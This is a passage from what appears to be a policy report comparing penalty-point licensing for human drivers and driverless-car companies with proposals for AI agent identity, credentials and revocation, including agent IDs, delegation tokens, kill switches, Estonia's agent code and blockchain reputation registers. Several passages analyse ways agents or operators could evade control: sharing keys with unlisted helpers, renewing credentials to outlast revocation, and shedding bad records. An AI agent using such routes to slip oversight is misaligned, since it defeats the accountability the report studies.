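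Sharif relies on live status queries, the method Let's Encrypt recently abandoned. In this proposal, anyone dealing with an agent should query its status at every interaction, and issuers should update the answers within 60 seconds of a revocation. This would nearly eliminate the delay, but about 130,000 agents, each acting once a second, would generate as many queries as Let's Encrypt received at its peak. The issuer would also learn where each agent shops and how often, which would reveal as much as a browsing history if the agent is a personal one.

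The draft also includes a kill switch, an internet address through which an authorised person can order the platform running the agent to stop it at once. If the address can't be reached, the platform must treat the agent as revoked. This is safer than continuing when a revocation check fails, as browsers do, but an attacker could then stop an agent by taking the address offline. A kill switch also depends on the platform's cooperation, so it helps more against a malfunctioning agent than against a dishonest operator.

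Revocation becomes even more complicated when agents pass their authority on to other agents. Suppose the user from the first section lets a shopping agent spend 500 euros on a washing machine. The shopping agent asks a second agent to negotiate the price, and the second agent asks a third to make the payment. If the user then withdraws the shopping agent's authority, the payment agent has to stop too, even though nobody has revoked its credential.

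*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes how this should work. Each agent can pass on only permissions it has, and each grant can be revoked separately. The shop receives the whole chain of grants and checks every link before accepting the payment, so revoking one link disables everything below it and leaves the rest of the chain valid. Each party in the chain also knows it can hold the party it delegated to responsible.

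Missing answers become a bigger problem when the shop has to check every link. If each status query gets an answer 99% of the time and the shop refuses the order whenever one is missing, it would turn away about 5% of legitimate orders that depend on a chain of five credentials. Shops would be tempted to carry on without an answer, just as browser makers were.

Expiry can replace some of these checks, but only if no credential outlasts the one it came from. Suppose a shop checks only the last credential in a chain of five, each lasting an hour. The issuer refuses to renew the first, but just before it expires, its holder grants the second agent another hour, and each agent later does the same for the next. The last agent can keep ordering for up to five hours, which is 18,000 orders at one a second. If each credential had to expire no later than the one above it, all five would expire within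 the first hour. Sharif's delegation rules limit a new agent's level of trust, its permissions and its right to delegate further, but not its certificate's lifetime. An agent certified for one day could therefore create another that is certified for a year. The draft does recommend checking every certificate in the chain for revocation, but that wouldn't catch a parent certificate that had merely expired.

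None of this is in general use yet. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources and found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace an agent's authority back to the person who first gave it. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If one agent may "manage orders" and the next may "purchase", a shop can't tell automatically whether the second permission is narrower than the first.

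Agents may also bypass the chain. An operator could forbid an agent to delegate, but Bucci and colleagues consider such bans counterproductive, because the agent can still share its secret key with a helper or forward the helper's requests as its own. The shop then sees only the first agent. Revoking that agent's credential still stops the helper, but nobody can stop the helper alone or tell which of the two committed a violation, so any penalty points would go to the agent whose key was used. Revocation also doesn't affect anything the helper has already acquired, such as its own account at the shop.

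## Permits for driverless cars

Most credentials for AI agents exist only as drafts, but driverless cars already operate under permits that a regulator can withdraw for the cars' behavior. California has allowed cars without a driver since 2018 and has suspended the permits of two companies. The companies are few and spend billions on their software, so they are unlikely to close and reopen under a new name as trucking firms do. The regulator has struggled mainly to find out what the cars did and to choose a suitable sanction.

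### Who holds the permit and who gets the ticket

The company, rather than the car, holds the permit. California's *Adopted Regulatory Text* provides for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to issue it to a "manufacturer", meaning the company that equips the car with autonomous technology. Waymo, the largest such company, both develops the driving software and operates the taxi service.

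Testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment each require a separate permit. A company needs the deployment permit before it can charge passengers. A permit covers only the conditions that the company says its cars can handle, such as certain areas, types of road and weather. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver. Six had received a permit to test without a driver, and three had received a permit to deploy driverless cars. Another state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, licenses the taxi services.

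Police give traffic tickets to drivers, so a driverless car could break the rules without anyone being ticketed. NBC Los Angeles' *Driverless cars immune from traffic tickets in California under current laws* quotes a memo in which San Francisco's police chief told officers not to issue citations for moving violations to cars in driverless mode. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025) reports that in September 2025, San Bruno police stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but had nobody to cite.

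Waymo does get parking tickets, because they go to the vehicle's owner. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) counted 4,178 in San Francisco in 2025, or about 80 a week, and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July, or about 145 a week. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) put the fines at $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. Much of the increase must be due to the growing fleet, but fines of this size evidently haven't solved the problem. The title of Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) suggests that the tickets pile up because cars running the same software make the same parking mistakes.

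### The Cruise suspension

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, used to compete with Waymo in San Francisco. In August 2023, days after the Public Utilities Commission let it expand, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which seemed too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

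On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day, and the two later disagreed about what happened at the meeting. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shared the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to show several regulators the full video, but that poor internet connections had probably prevented some regulators from seeing it clearly. The firm also found that the employees knew about the dragging and didn't mention it.

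The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October 2023, with no set end date. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites separate legal grounds for finding that the cars weren't safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. According to *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*, the company had five days to appeal but instead stopped its driverless service across the country.

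The measures that followed were each aimed at either the driving or the disclosure.

| Measure | For the driving | For misleading officials |
|---|---|---|
| DMV suspension, October 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Recall of 950 cars for a software update, November 2023 | Yes | No |
| Public Utilities Commission penalty of $112,500, June 2024 | No | Yes |
| Federal road safety agency penalty of $1.5 million, September 2024 | No | Yes |
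| Federal criminal fine of $500,000, November 2024 | No | Yes |

The three fines total about $2.1 million, and all were for what Cruise told officials or left out. Cruise also reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million in a settlement.

Cruise might have faced a long suspension even if it had told the DMV everything about the crash. Trust seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the software, since Cruise had a fix within weeks but never got its driverless permits back. However, the DMV had also been strict with Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. Nobody was hurt and Pony.ai corrected its software immediately, yet the DMV did not let the company drive again until late 2022, and then only with a safety driver.

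General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than 10 billion dollars on the company. It blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension must have made both problems worse by giving Waymo more than a year without its main rival in San Francisco. Losing the permit therefore probably cost Cruise far more than the fines did.

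### A notice that the company delivers

Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a driverless-car company when they see one of its cars break a traffic rule. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains the procedure. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers, and may first tell the car's remote operator about it. The company has 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marked it urgent because the car's driving put people at risk. The DMV can then request video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

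The California Assembly Transportation Committee points out that the police don't have to send the DMV a copy of a notice, and that it isn't clear how they could check that one has arrived. It also notes that there is no set penalty for the violation, whereas a human driver pays a fine and eventually loses the licence. The company risks more by failing to forward a notice than by committing the violation, because the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit for not forwarding one.

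Even without a penalty, the notices could be useful. They give the DMV reports from outside the company, and a series of similar notices could reveal a software fault before anyone gets hurt. This depends on officers bothering to write them. Officers know that a driver who gets a speeding ticket will be penalized, but they can't be sure that a notice will lead to any penalty for the company.

### Restricting part of a permit

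The rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 also let it restrict a permit without suspending it. It can limit how many cars a company runs and where, when, how fast and in what weather they drive, or require a safety driver under certain conditions. To get a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV can now impose reductions like the one Cruise accepted in August 2023 without the company's consent.

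Waymo's freeway service has been the main test so far. On 18 May 2026, its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the recall report Waymo filed in June, which listed more than a dozen such incursions. Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

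The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". It noted that the incursions had continued despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo will have to prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that the cars hadn't hit anything.

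The DMV acted six days after the incident on Route 101, compared with 22 days in Cruise's case. It could also justify acting before anyone got hurt, because Waymo's taxis could keep using other streets. A full suspension would have halted a service that was already making over a million trips a month in September 2025. Waymo also paused its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

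Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, a low overall crash rate doesn't protect a road worker standing in a closed lane. A system that judged the company only by its overall record, like the ranking of American trucking firms, might never have flagged the company. The DMV could address a specific weakness in a driver that may be very good on average by restricting only freeway driving.

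However, the ban shows that the earlier measures weren't enough. It is too early to know whether Waymo will solve the problem this time, and the DMV has not said when it will decide.

### The same fault in every car

If robotaxis run the same software, any sanction has to apply to the company or the whole fleet. Taking one car out of service achieves almost nothing because the others pose the same danger, whereas suspending a dangerous human driver takes that danger off the road.

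Identical cars can also fail at the same moment. When a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requested confirmation from a remote employee, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. The city's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Human drivers would have handled the dark signals in different ways, some of them badly, but they wouldn't all have been waiting for the same small group of people.

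But a correction can reach every car too. Waymo's recall in June covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis. Such a recall is usually a software update, so the cars don't have to go to a garage. If the update works, the improvement is permanent, whereas the Ontario drivers described earlier were safer for only a month or two after a conviction.

But an update may not fix the fault. Waymo's cars entered a closed construction area again about five months after the recall. The update may have covered only certain kinds of closure, or a later change may have undone part of it. Either way, the regulator can't treat the fault as fixed just because the company has installed new software.

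It is hard to check whether an update has fixed a rare fault. Suppose that a fleet enters a closed construction area once every million freeway miles on average. Even if the update made no difference, the fleet would have a 5% chance of driving the next 3 million miles without an incursion. Twenty test cars driving 300 miles a day would take 500 days to cover that distance. The company could get an answer faster by sending the cars into real or simulated construction zones, but the DMV would then have to judge whether the tests were difficult enough.

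### Getting the evidence from the company

A driverless car records far more about a crash than a human driver could remember, but the recordings belong to the company, and the DMV has often known little. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the DMV learned about cars stuck in traffic only from social media and the news. Under the 2018 rules, companies had to report crashes involving cars with a deployment permit to the federal government, but not to the DMV. The Frisc found that Waymo had sent the DMV no report about a six-car pile-up in January 2025 in which a man died. A speeding human driver caused that crash, but the company should presumably still have to report it to the DMV.

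The new rules close much of this gap. Companies must report crashes whatever permit they hold. They must also report system failures, total mileage and every time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. They must say whether several of their cars got stuck at once, which should help reveal faults like the one during the power cut. The DMV can request more information through what Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) calls a "Preliminary Information Notice", and can act against a company that fails to respond.

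The California DMV's draft rules, *Express Terms* (2025), still look too narrow in one respect. They define the compulsory data recorder as one that covers the 30 seconds before a collision, but the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian afterwards. Companies record much more than the minimum, though the DMV would still have to ask for the extra data.

Because so much depends on the company's honesty, it makes sense to punish concealment separately and more severely than most driving errors, as the law does with drivers who leave the scene of a crash. Cruise's fines of $2.1 million were probably too small to deter concealment on their own, given what the permit was worth. The suspension was a much stronger warning to other companies.

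### Leaving the state, and Britain's national system

A company can avoid California's permit rules by testing in another state. In December 2016 Uber tested self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, claiming it didn't need one because a person sat behind the wheel. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian there. Nobody knows whether California's permit process would have prevented the death.

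Britain is building a national system, so a company can't escape it by moving to another city. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two kinds of company. The authorised self-driving entity, usually the carmaker or software developer, submits a vehicle for approval and is responsible for how it drives. If nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to take over, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns. One company can fill both roles. Someone in the driver's seat of a private car can't be prosecuted for the way it drives while the system is in control, but remains responsible for things like insurance.

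The sanctions rise in steps. The regulator can order a company to correct a problem or make amends to people it has harmed, or it can fine the company. It can also change, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation or the operator's licence. If a vehicle makes a driving error that would be an offence for a human driver, the company can face these sanctions but not an ordinary prosecution for bad driving. This follows the advice of the Law Commissions, which review British law and wanted investigators to concentrate on preventing future accidents.

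The Act is much harsher about concealment. A company that gives false safety information or withholds it commits a crime, and individual managers can go to prison for up to two years, or 14 if the offence is connected with a death or serious injury. Under this law, a Cruise manager who had watched the video and said nothing about the dragging could have faced prosecution personally.

Nobody can yet say how well the British system works. In June 2025 the government said it would put the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. It planned to allow small trials of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

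### Would points work for a fleet?

Neither California nor Britain gives penalty points to driverless-car companies, and detailed proposals to do so are hard to find. Shenzhen, in China, explicitly ruled them out in 2022. When a car there breaks a rule with nobody driving, the police deal with its owner or manager but don't apply the points system for drivers. California's rules for driverless cars mention points only for people. Test drivers may have at most one point on their licence, and remote operators none. Pony.ai lost a permit for a second time because of safety violations on its test drivers' records.

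The best argument for penalty points is that they would give California's notices a definite consequence. A company can't now know how many notices would lead to a restriction, and the DMV may find it hard to act against a service so many people use. A published threshold would make the decision more predictable and harder to put off.

The threshold is hard to set. A driver in California can lose their licence after 4 points in a year, and most moving violations add one point. If the same limit applied to Waymo as a single driver, four illegal U-turns anywhere in the state could end the service. Adjusting the limit for miles driven would make it too lenient. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between the start of 2023 and September 2025, or about 22 million a year. If a typical person drives 12,000 miles a year, Waymo drives as much as 1,860 people, so its limit would be about 7,500 points. The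 company could then commit 20 violations a day without losing its permit, and the three cars that entered the closed area on Route 101 would hardly have mattered.

It isn't obvious how many violations those three cars committed. Counting cars gives three, but if one fault sent them all into the closure, it might be fairer to count one. The incident also repeated what had happened in May, which seems to make it more serious than either count reflects. The DMV could consider all of this because it was free to look at the cause, which a points total would have hidden.

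Points could also make the notices less reliable. The company itself forwards them to the DMV, and it would have a strong reason to withhold some if each one brought it closer to losing a permit worth billions. To attach points safely, California would at least have to require the police to send a copy of each notice directly to the DMV.

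## Government and industry plans for AI agent identity

A penalty-point system for AI agents needs a way to identify the agent each record belongs to. Since 2024, researchers, governments and payment companies have published many plans for giving agents an identity, but none of the main ones includes penalty points. Most limit in advance what an agent may do, but do not cover what should happen if it causes trouble anyway.

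### An ID for each running copy

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one conversation with one user. The ID includes an identifier, with one part shared by all instances of the system and another unique to each instance. It also includes attributes, which are any information that might help someone decide whether to deal with the instance. An aircraft's tail number is similar in that people can use it to look up that particular plane's maintenance and incident history.

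One proposal is for operators to include in each AI instance's ID a system card (a document describing the AI system), a database of incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created it or that it created. If a scammer's agent created dozens of others to make phone calls, for example, the police could follow the links between IDs from one caller back to the original agent, even if different operators ran the callers.

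The incident database would at first cover the whole system, such as everything reported about one version of GPT-4. Chan and his co-authors would record incidents for each instance only if instances begin to last longer. They also mention the possibility of a record for each user, which could reveal a careless user whom the other records would miss. Suppose someone runs 200 instances in a month, each for a single purchase, and 20 of them break a shop's rules. No instance has more than one violation, and none still exists at the end of the month. The system's record would mix the 20 violations with those of perhaps a million other users.

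Chan and colleagues warn that services might use records of users to rank people and shut some out unfairly. They think it may be appropriate to attach a user's identity only when the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system works with critical infrastructure.

The paper also describes how an agent could lose access. In its example, an agent is collecting recommendations for its user when it malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can block the agent's ID and use it to notify the operator, which investigates after several reports and may shut the agent down. If the forums could only cancel the agent's access keys, the agent could switch to new ones. But the operator decides how many reports are enough, and it may be earning money from the user it is investigating. The paper acknowledges that some operators might not respond at all.

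A user can also get rid of a bad record by copying the conversation into a new chat, which gets a new ID with no link to the old one. A trucking firm had to pay 300 dollars to start again, while copying a conversation is free and takes a few seconds. The operator could look for suspiciously similar conversations, but the paper describes such checks as invasive and suitable only for high-stakes uses, if at all.

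One paper on AI agent IDs suggests that people may hesitate to lend theirs, because a borrower could do lasting damage to an ID's reputation. That seems right for an ID that its owner will need again, but an agent instance created for one purchase has no reputation to protect. Losing an ID might not matter much anyway, because the paper recommends that services still admit agents without one, although they could limit how many requests such agents make. This is reasonable while IDs are experimental, but an agent with a blocked ID could continue without it at a slower rate.

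Attackers could also attach somebody else's ID to their own agents, so that an innocent user gets the blame. The paper therefore advises investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. The same advice would apply to an authority issuing penalty points.

### Certificates and incident reports

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, published a year later, several of the same researchers (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) looked at what agents would need besides IDs. They use "identity binding" to mean establishing who a person or company is and linking them to an agent, much as a number plate and a register link a car to its keeper. The identity needn't be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when there is a legal claim, as internet providers do with their customers' details.

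The paper also proposes certificates that make claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, how it treats sensitive information and how much it may do without human approval. An issuer could revoke a certificate, but the paper lists the conditions for doing so among its open research questions. A points threshold could be one such condition. The paper also notes that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated the longer it runs, which is a reason to let certificates expire even if nobody has reported a violation.

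A certificate is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that the certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal of approval. An agent licence that was easy to get could attract the worst operators in the same way.

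Chan and colleagues want both people and other agents to report violations. An operator can see what its own agent does, but not necessarily what happens to the agent it interacts with. If somebody runs an agent on a home computer, there may be no operator watching, so reports from others could be the only source of information. Some civil society groups already collect reports of AI incidents, but only from humans, and neither governments nor companies have committed to responding.

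The paper warns about false reports, since AI systems are getting better at writing convincing ones in bulk. Honest mistakes would also be a problem. If an agent places 10,000 orders a month and 1 in 1,000 leads to a mistaken complaint, it collects 10 complaints a month. If 12 complaints cost it its licence, it would lose the licence in about five weeks without having done anything wrong. French drivers lose points only after an offence is legally established, and a points system for agents would need an equivalent rule.

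Reversing an agent's action may be more useful to the victim than punishing anybody. If an agent buys the wrong washing machine, its user mainly wants the money back. The paper proposes "rollbacks" for such cases, but notes that developers and users have less reason to prevent mistakes if somebody else pays to undo them. As one remedy, it suggests making users pay part of the cost. This would work like a small fine for each mistake, but wouldn't escalate as penalties do in a points system.

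### Permissions signed by the user

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) starts from the user instead of the instance. Its scheme extends the technology that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another, and uses three signed records called tokens. One identifies the user and another describes the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which links the other two and sets out what the agent may do. The delegation token should have an expiry time or an address where a shop can check whether the user has withdrawn it. It can also include an address for logs of what the agent did.

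The user therefore answers for the agent. The logs could provide evidence of violations, but the scheme does not count violations and has no rule for withdrawing an agent's permission after a certain number.

The scheme protects mainly by preventing violations. In the example from the first section, an agent with a limit of 500 euros spends 700. Under this scheme, the shop could see the limit and refuse the payment. This works even on an instance that is about to disappear and has no licence to lose, and it doesn't depend on anyone detecting a violation later.

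But the same agent might sign its user up for an unwanted insurance policy at 15 euros a month, well within the limit. South and colleagues argue that this is harder to prevent. Ordinary software can reliably enforce limits on resources, such as which folders an agent may open or which websites it may visit. Precise rules about which tasks it may carry out are much harder to write, because there are so many possible tasks. They suggest having a language model turn the user's instructions into formal rules for the user to check. They also suggest asking the user to approve risky actions, but people who get too many requests start approving them without reading.

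Limits on an agent's permissions address problems the user could foresee and define. Penalty points, which record past violations, would be more useful when an agent stays within its permissions but still harms somebody.

### Payment companies and business software

Payment companies have done the most to put limits into practice. *Provable Authority* (2026) summarises the main schemes. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user's approval is a signed "mandate" tied to the contents of the transaction. If the user approves a particular washing machine for 480 euros, the agent can't use that approval to buy a different one. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop verify which agent it is dealing with, and a protocol from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe standardises the checkout.

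If an agent can use a signed mandate more than once, it might buy two washing machines with one approval by sending several requests at the same moment. Lan and colleagues have proposed an addition to Google's protocol that would make each mandate work only once.

*Provable Authority* then proposes a system for companies that treats agents and human employees alike. Before each transaction, the system checks an up-to-date record of what the employee or agent may do. It then reserves the amount against a per-transaction limit and a total limit, and issues a single-use credential. The amount left under the total limit resembles a French driver's points balance in that the holder can do less as it falls, but good purchases reduce it as quickly as bad ones.

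Card networks could add something closer to penalty points fairly easily. They already charge shops that have too many disputed payments, and can eventually exclude them. They measure disputes relative to sales, so shops aren't penalized simply for selling more. The networks could apply a similar rule to firms that run shopping agents without a new law. This would affect only agents that pay by card, but losing card payments would end most shopping services.

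Software firms offer products that manage the access of a company's agents from their creation to their retirement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists Microsoft's Entra Agent ID among them, but concludes that the existing products and protocols don't settle who is legally responsible for what an agent does. In February 2026, the American standards institute NIST began consulting on how organisations should identify their agents, control their access and log their actions. These measures should make violations easier to trace within a company, but a shop that deals with the company's agent would still need access to the results.

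Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no country had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by risk, but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international document on AI safety, includes the principle that agents should have a traceable identity. Holding someone responsible for an agent's actions requires tracing the agent, but a government still has to decide who is responsible.

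### Estonia's agent code

On 16 June 2026 Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved an advisory council's proposal to create official identities for AI agents, with each agent linked to a person. According to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), the aim was to let people and companies use an agent without giving it access to everything. For example, someone could allow an agent only to view data, prepare a document, or make payments up to a set amount.

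Press coverage overstated the plan. Bloomberg's headline referred to legal rights for bots, and Euronews' headline, *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026), implied that the codes were finished. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, argues in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that the idea was much more modest, though he was giving a personal view of the design then under discussion.

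Every resident of Estonia has a personal code that government offices, banks and pharmacies all use to identify them. The code isn't secret, and it's useless without the owner's ID card or phone and PIN. Estonians can also authorise each other to act for them online. An accountant who files a company's taxes logs in as themselves, so the tax office can see who is filing, what the owner has allowed them to do and when the permission ends. The tax and customs system alone has more than 190 permissions. If software files the same return with the owner's login, the return appears to come from the owner.

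Under the design Ilves describes, each person could get a second code for their machines, held in a separate register and probably beginning with a 9. The code would cover all of the person's machines rather than a particular agent, because somebody might run dozens of agents in a day and replace them often. This would suit a points licence well, because violations would stay with the person when the software changed, and nobody could spread them over several codes.

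By October the government had narrowed the plan, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). It had originally intended to let both individuals and companies register several agents each. Now only individuals can take part at first, with one agent each, and the government will see how that works before going further. In June Michal had spoken of "official digital identities for AI agents", but Liina Vahtras, the minister responsible, said that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, not give agents identities of their own.

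The narrower version is easier to test, but it leaves out the operators that could do the most damage. A person with one agent might overspend or send a wrong form, while a company might run thousands of agents that all make the same mistake. People could also escape a bad record by changing software if the replacement for their one registered agent came with a new code.

Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections to the draft, calling it incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. It advised ministries not to approve the draft as written. Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, said that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign documents that is about as strong as an Estonian ID card. Otherwise, people might give broad powers to an agent that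 is easier to attack than they are. Daily Baltic reports that no ministry approved the draft by the deadline, and that the only government body to approve it was the State Chancellery.

Ansper's objection applies even more strongly to a points system. If a criminal could easily impersonate a registered agent, the agent's owner would get the points for whatever the criminal did.

Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code, according to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026). The bill's stated aims include keeping agents' actions safe and under control and linking them to a particular person. Supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a PR trick, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). The bill still needs parliament's approval.

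Neither the June announcement nor the later reports mention a record of violations or a rule for revoking the code. Revoking it might achieve little, because the owner could go back to giving the agent a personal login, and the tax office would again see only the owner. Suspending drivers has the same weakness, since some keep driving.

### China's identity codes

Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that China's market regulator released a national standard for connecting AI agents on 26 June 2026. Its seven parts cover topics including the overall architecture, identity codes and the tools that agents use. State television said the standard would bring all agents under a single identity management system.

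The "digital ID card" seems to be mainly this identity code. Cao doesn't mention any rule on who is responsible for an agent or when an authority can suspend its code. Much of the stated purpose is commercial, to let companies plug in standard components, spend less on development and launch products sooner.

If every service required a valid code from a single system, withdrawing that code would cut an agent off everywhere, which an individual shop or payment network can't do. A mistaken or politically motivated withdrawal would also be much harder to escape. But this depends on whether Chinese companies have to use the standard, and many of China's national standards are only recommendations.

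### Licences for developers and users

Other proposals would license someone other than the agent or its operator. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an agency that would license developers of the most capable AI projects and could take the licence away. Such a licence could prevent the release of a dangerous model, but it would be a clumsy way to deal with one operator's misbehaving shopping agent.

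Another idea is to license the people who use advanced AI, as governments license drivers. In one version, users would take a five- to twelve-hour course on safety and ethics, followed by an exam. An international body such as ISO, which sets industrial standards, would decide what they had to learn. Independent organisations would issue the licences, and companies would have to check that their customers had one. Governments would audit those companies and penalise people who broke the rules. The licence would cover systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk and would normally be permanent.

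This proposal includes an exam like the driving test and penalties for using AI without a licence, but no points for violations that would add up until a user lost the licence. An exam also seems better suited to someone who asks a chatbot questions than to someone who leaves an agent to work alone for a day, because the second user may know all the rules and still not see what the agent does.

Critics of licences for using AI object that every licence ultimately rests on the threat of force. Driving licences do too, so the question is whether using AI is dangerous enough to justify one. Critics also expect the exam to test obedience to whatever a committee and its lobbyists prefer instead of expertise, and companies to use the rules to keep out competitors. They also don't want an international body to give China and Russia a vote on what software people may have.

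The proposal's supporters concede that users could turn to AI systems from countries that don't require a licence. They see international cooperation as the remedy, which some critics reject. The problem is probably worse for AI than for cars, because people can download a model and run it at home, where no company checks whether they have a licence.

### What stands in for penalty points

The table compares the plans that are specific enough for a comparison.

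| Plan | What is identified | Who answers for it | How it ends | Record of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDs for instances | One running copy | Operator, sometimes user | Services block it or the operator shuts it down | Incidents, at first for the whole system |
| Delegation tokens | User, agent and the permission that links them | User | It expires or the user withdraws it | Optional logs, no tally |
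| Google's payment mandates | One approved transaction | User who signed | It covers only that transaction | Receipts, no tally |
| Estonia's agent code | A person's registered agent | That person | No rule announced | None announced |
| Licence for users | A human user | That user | Normally permanent | None |

The incident database comes closest to a points record, but unlike a traffic authority's system, it has no independent body to decide whether a report is true, no scale to distinguish a minor nuisance from a serious fraud, and no total at which an agent has to stop. Most importantly, a driver's suspension applies on every road, but other services can ignore the database, so a blocked agent can look for one that doesn't check it.

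A government could fill these gaps by law, as Estonia may eventually do if its first trial goes well. Another option is to make each agent's history public and let each shop decide for itself. Chan and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask whether agent IDs should come with a registry or a system of reviews. Some developers have already started to build such registries, many of them on blockchains.

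## Open registers of agent reputation

Many of these registers follow *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a standard for recording agents on Ethereum, proposed to help agents from different organisations find each other and decide whom to trust. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain jointly, so no single company can delete an entry. The registers opened on Ethereum in January 2026 and on other blockchains soon after. They have attracted hundreds of thousands of entries, but few of the agents seem to work and much of the feedback looks fake.

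### What a record proves

The standard describes three registers. To join the identity register, an operator sends a request to a program on the blockchain and pays a small fee. The program issues a numbered token, which should point to a file with the agent's name, a description and the internet addresses where others can reach it. Nobody checks who the operator is or whether the agent exists. Whoever holds the token owns the identity and can sell it.

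The reputation register holds feedback from customers, who may be people or other agents. Each entry contains a number and can include labels for what the number measures and a link to further details. Customers can withdraw feedback later, but the register keeps the entry and marks it as withdrawn. The validation register is meant to hold the results of independent checks, such as repeating the agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working validation register on the three blockchains it studied, as of May 2026.

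Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, anyone except an agent's owner and authorised operators can rate the agent, without showing that they have ever dealt with it. An owner can get around this restriction by sending a few cents to a new address and leaving a rating from there. An earlier draft allowed feedback only from customers whom the agent had authorised. That would have kept strangers out, but *ERC-8004* acknowledged that operators could still use Sybil identities. An agent could presumably also have refused to authorise a customer who seemed likely to complain.

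A feedback entry proves that somebody who controls a given address submitted a given number. It doesn't prove that this person bought anything, or even that the number is about the agent. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an entry that gives an agent 100 points for privacy, but its comment praises audited versions of the standard and never mentions the agent.

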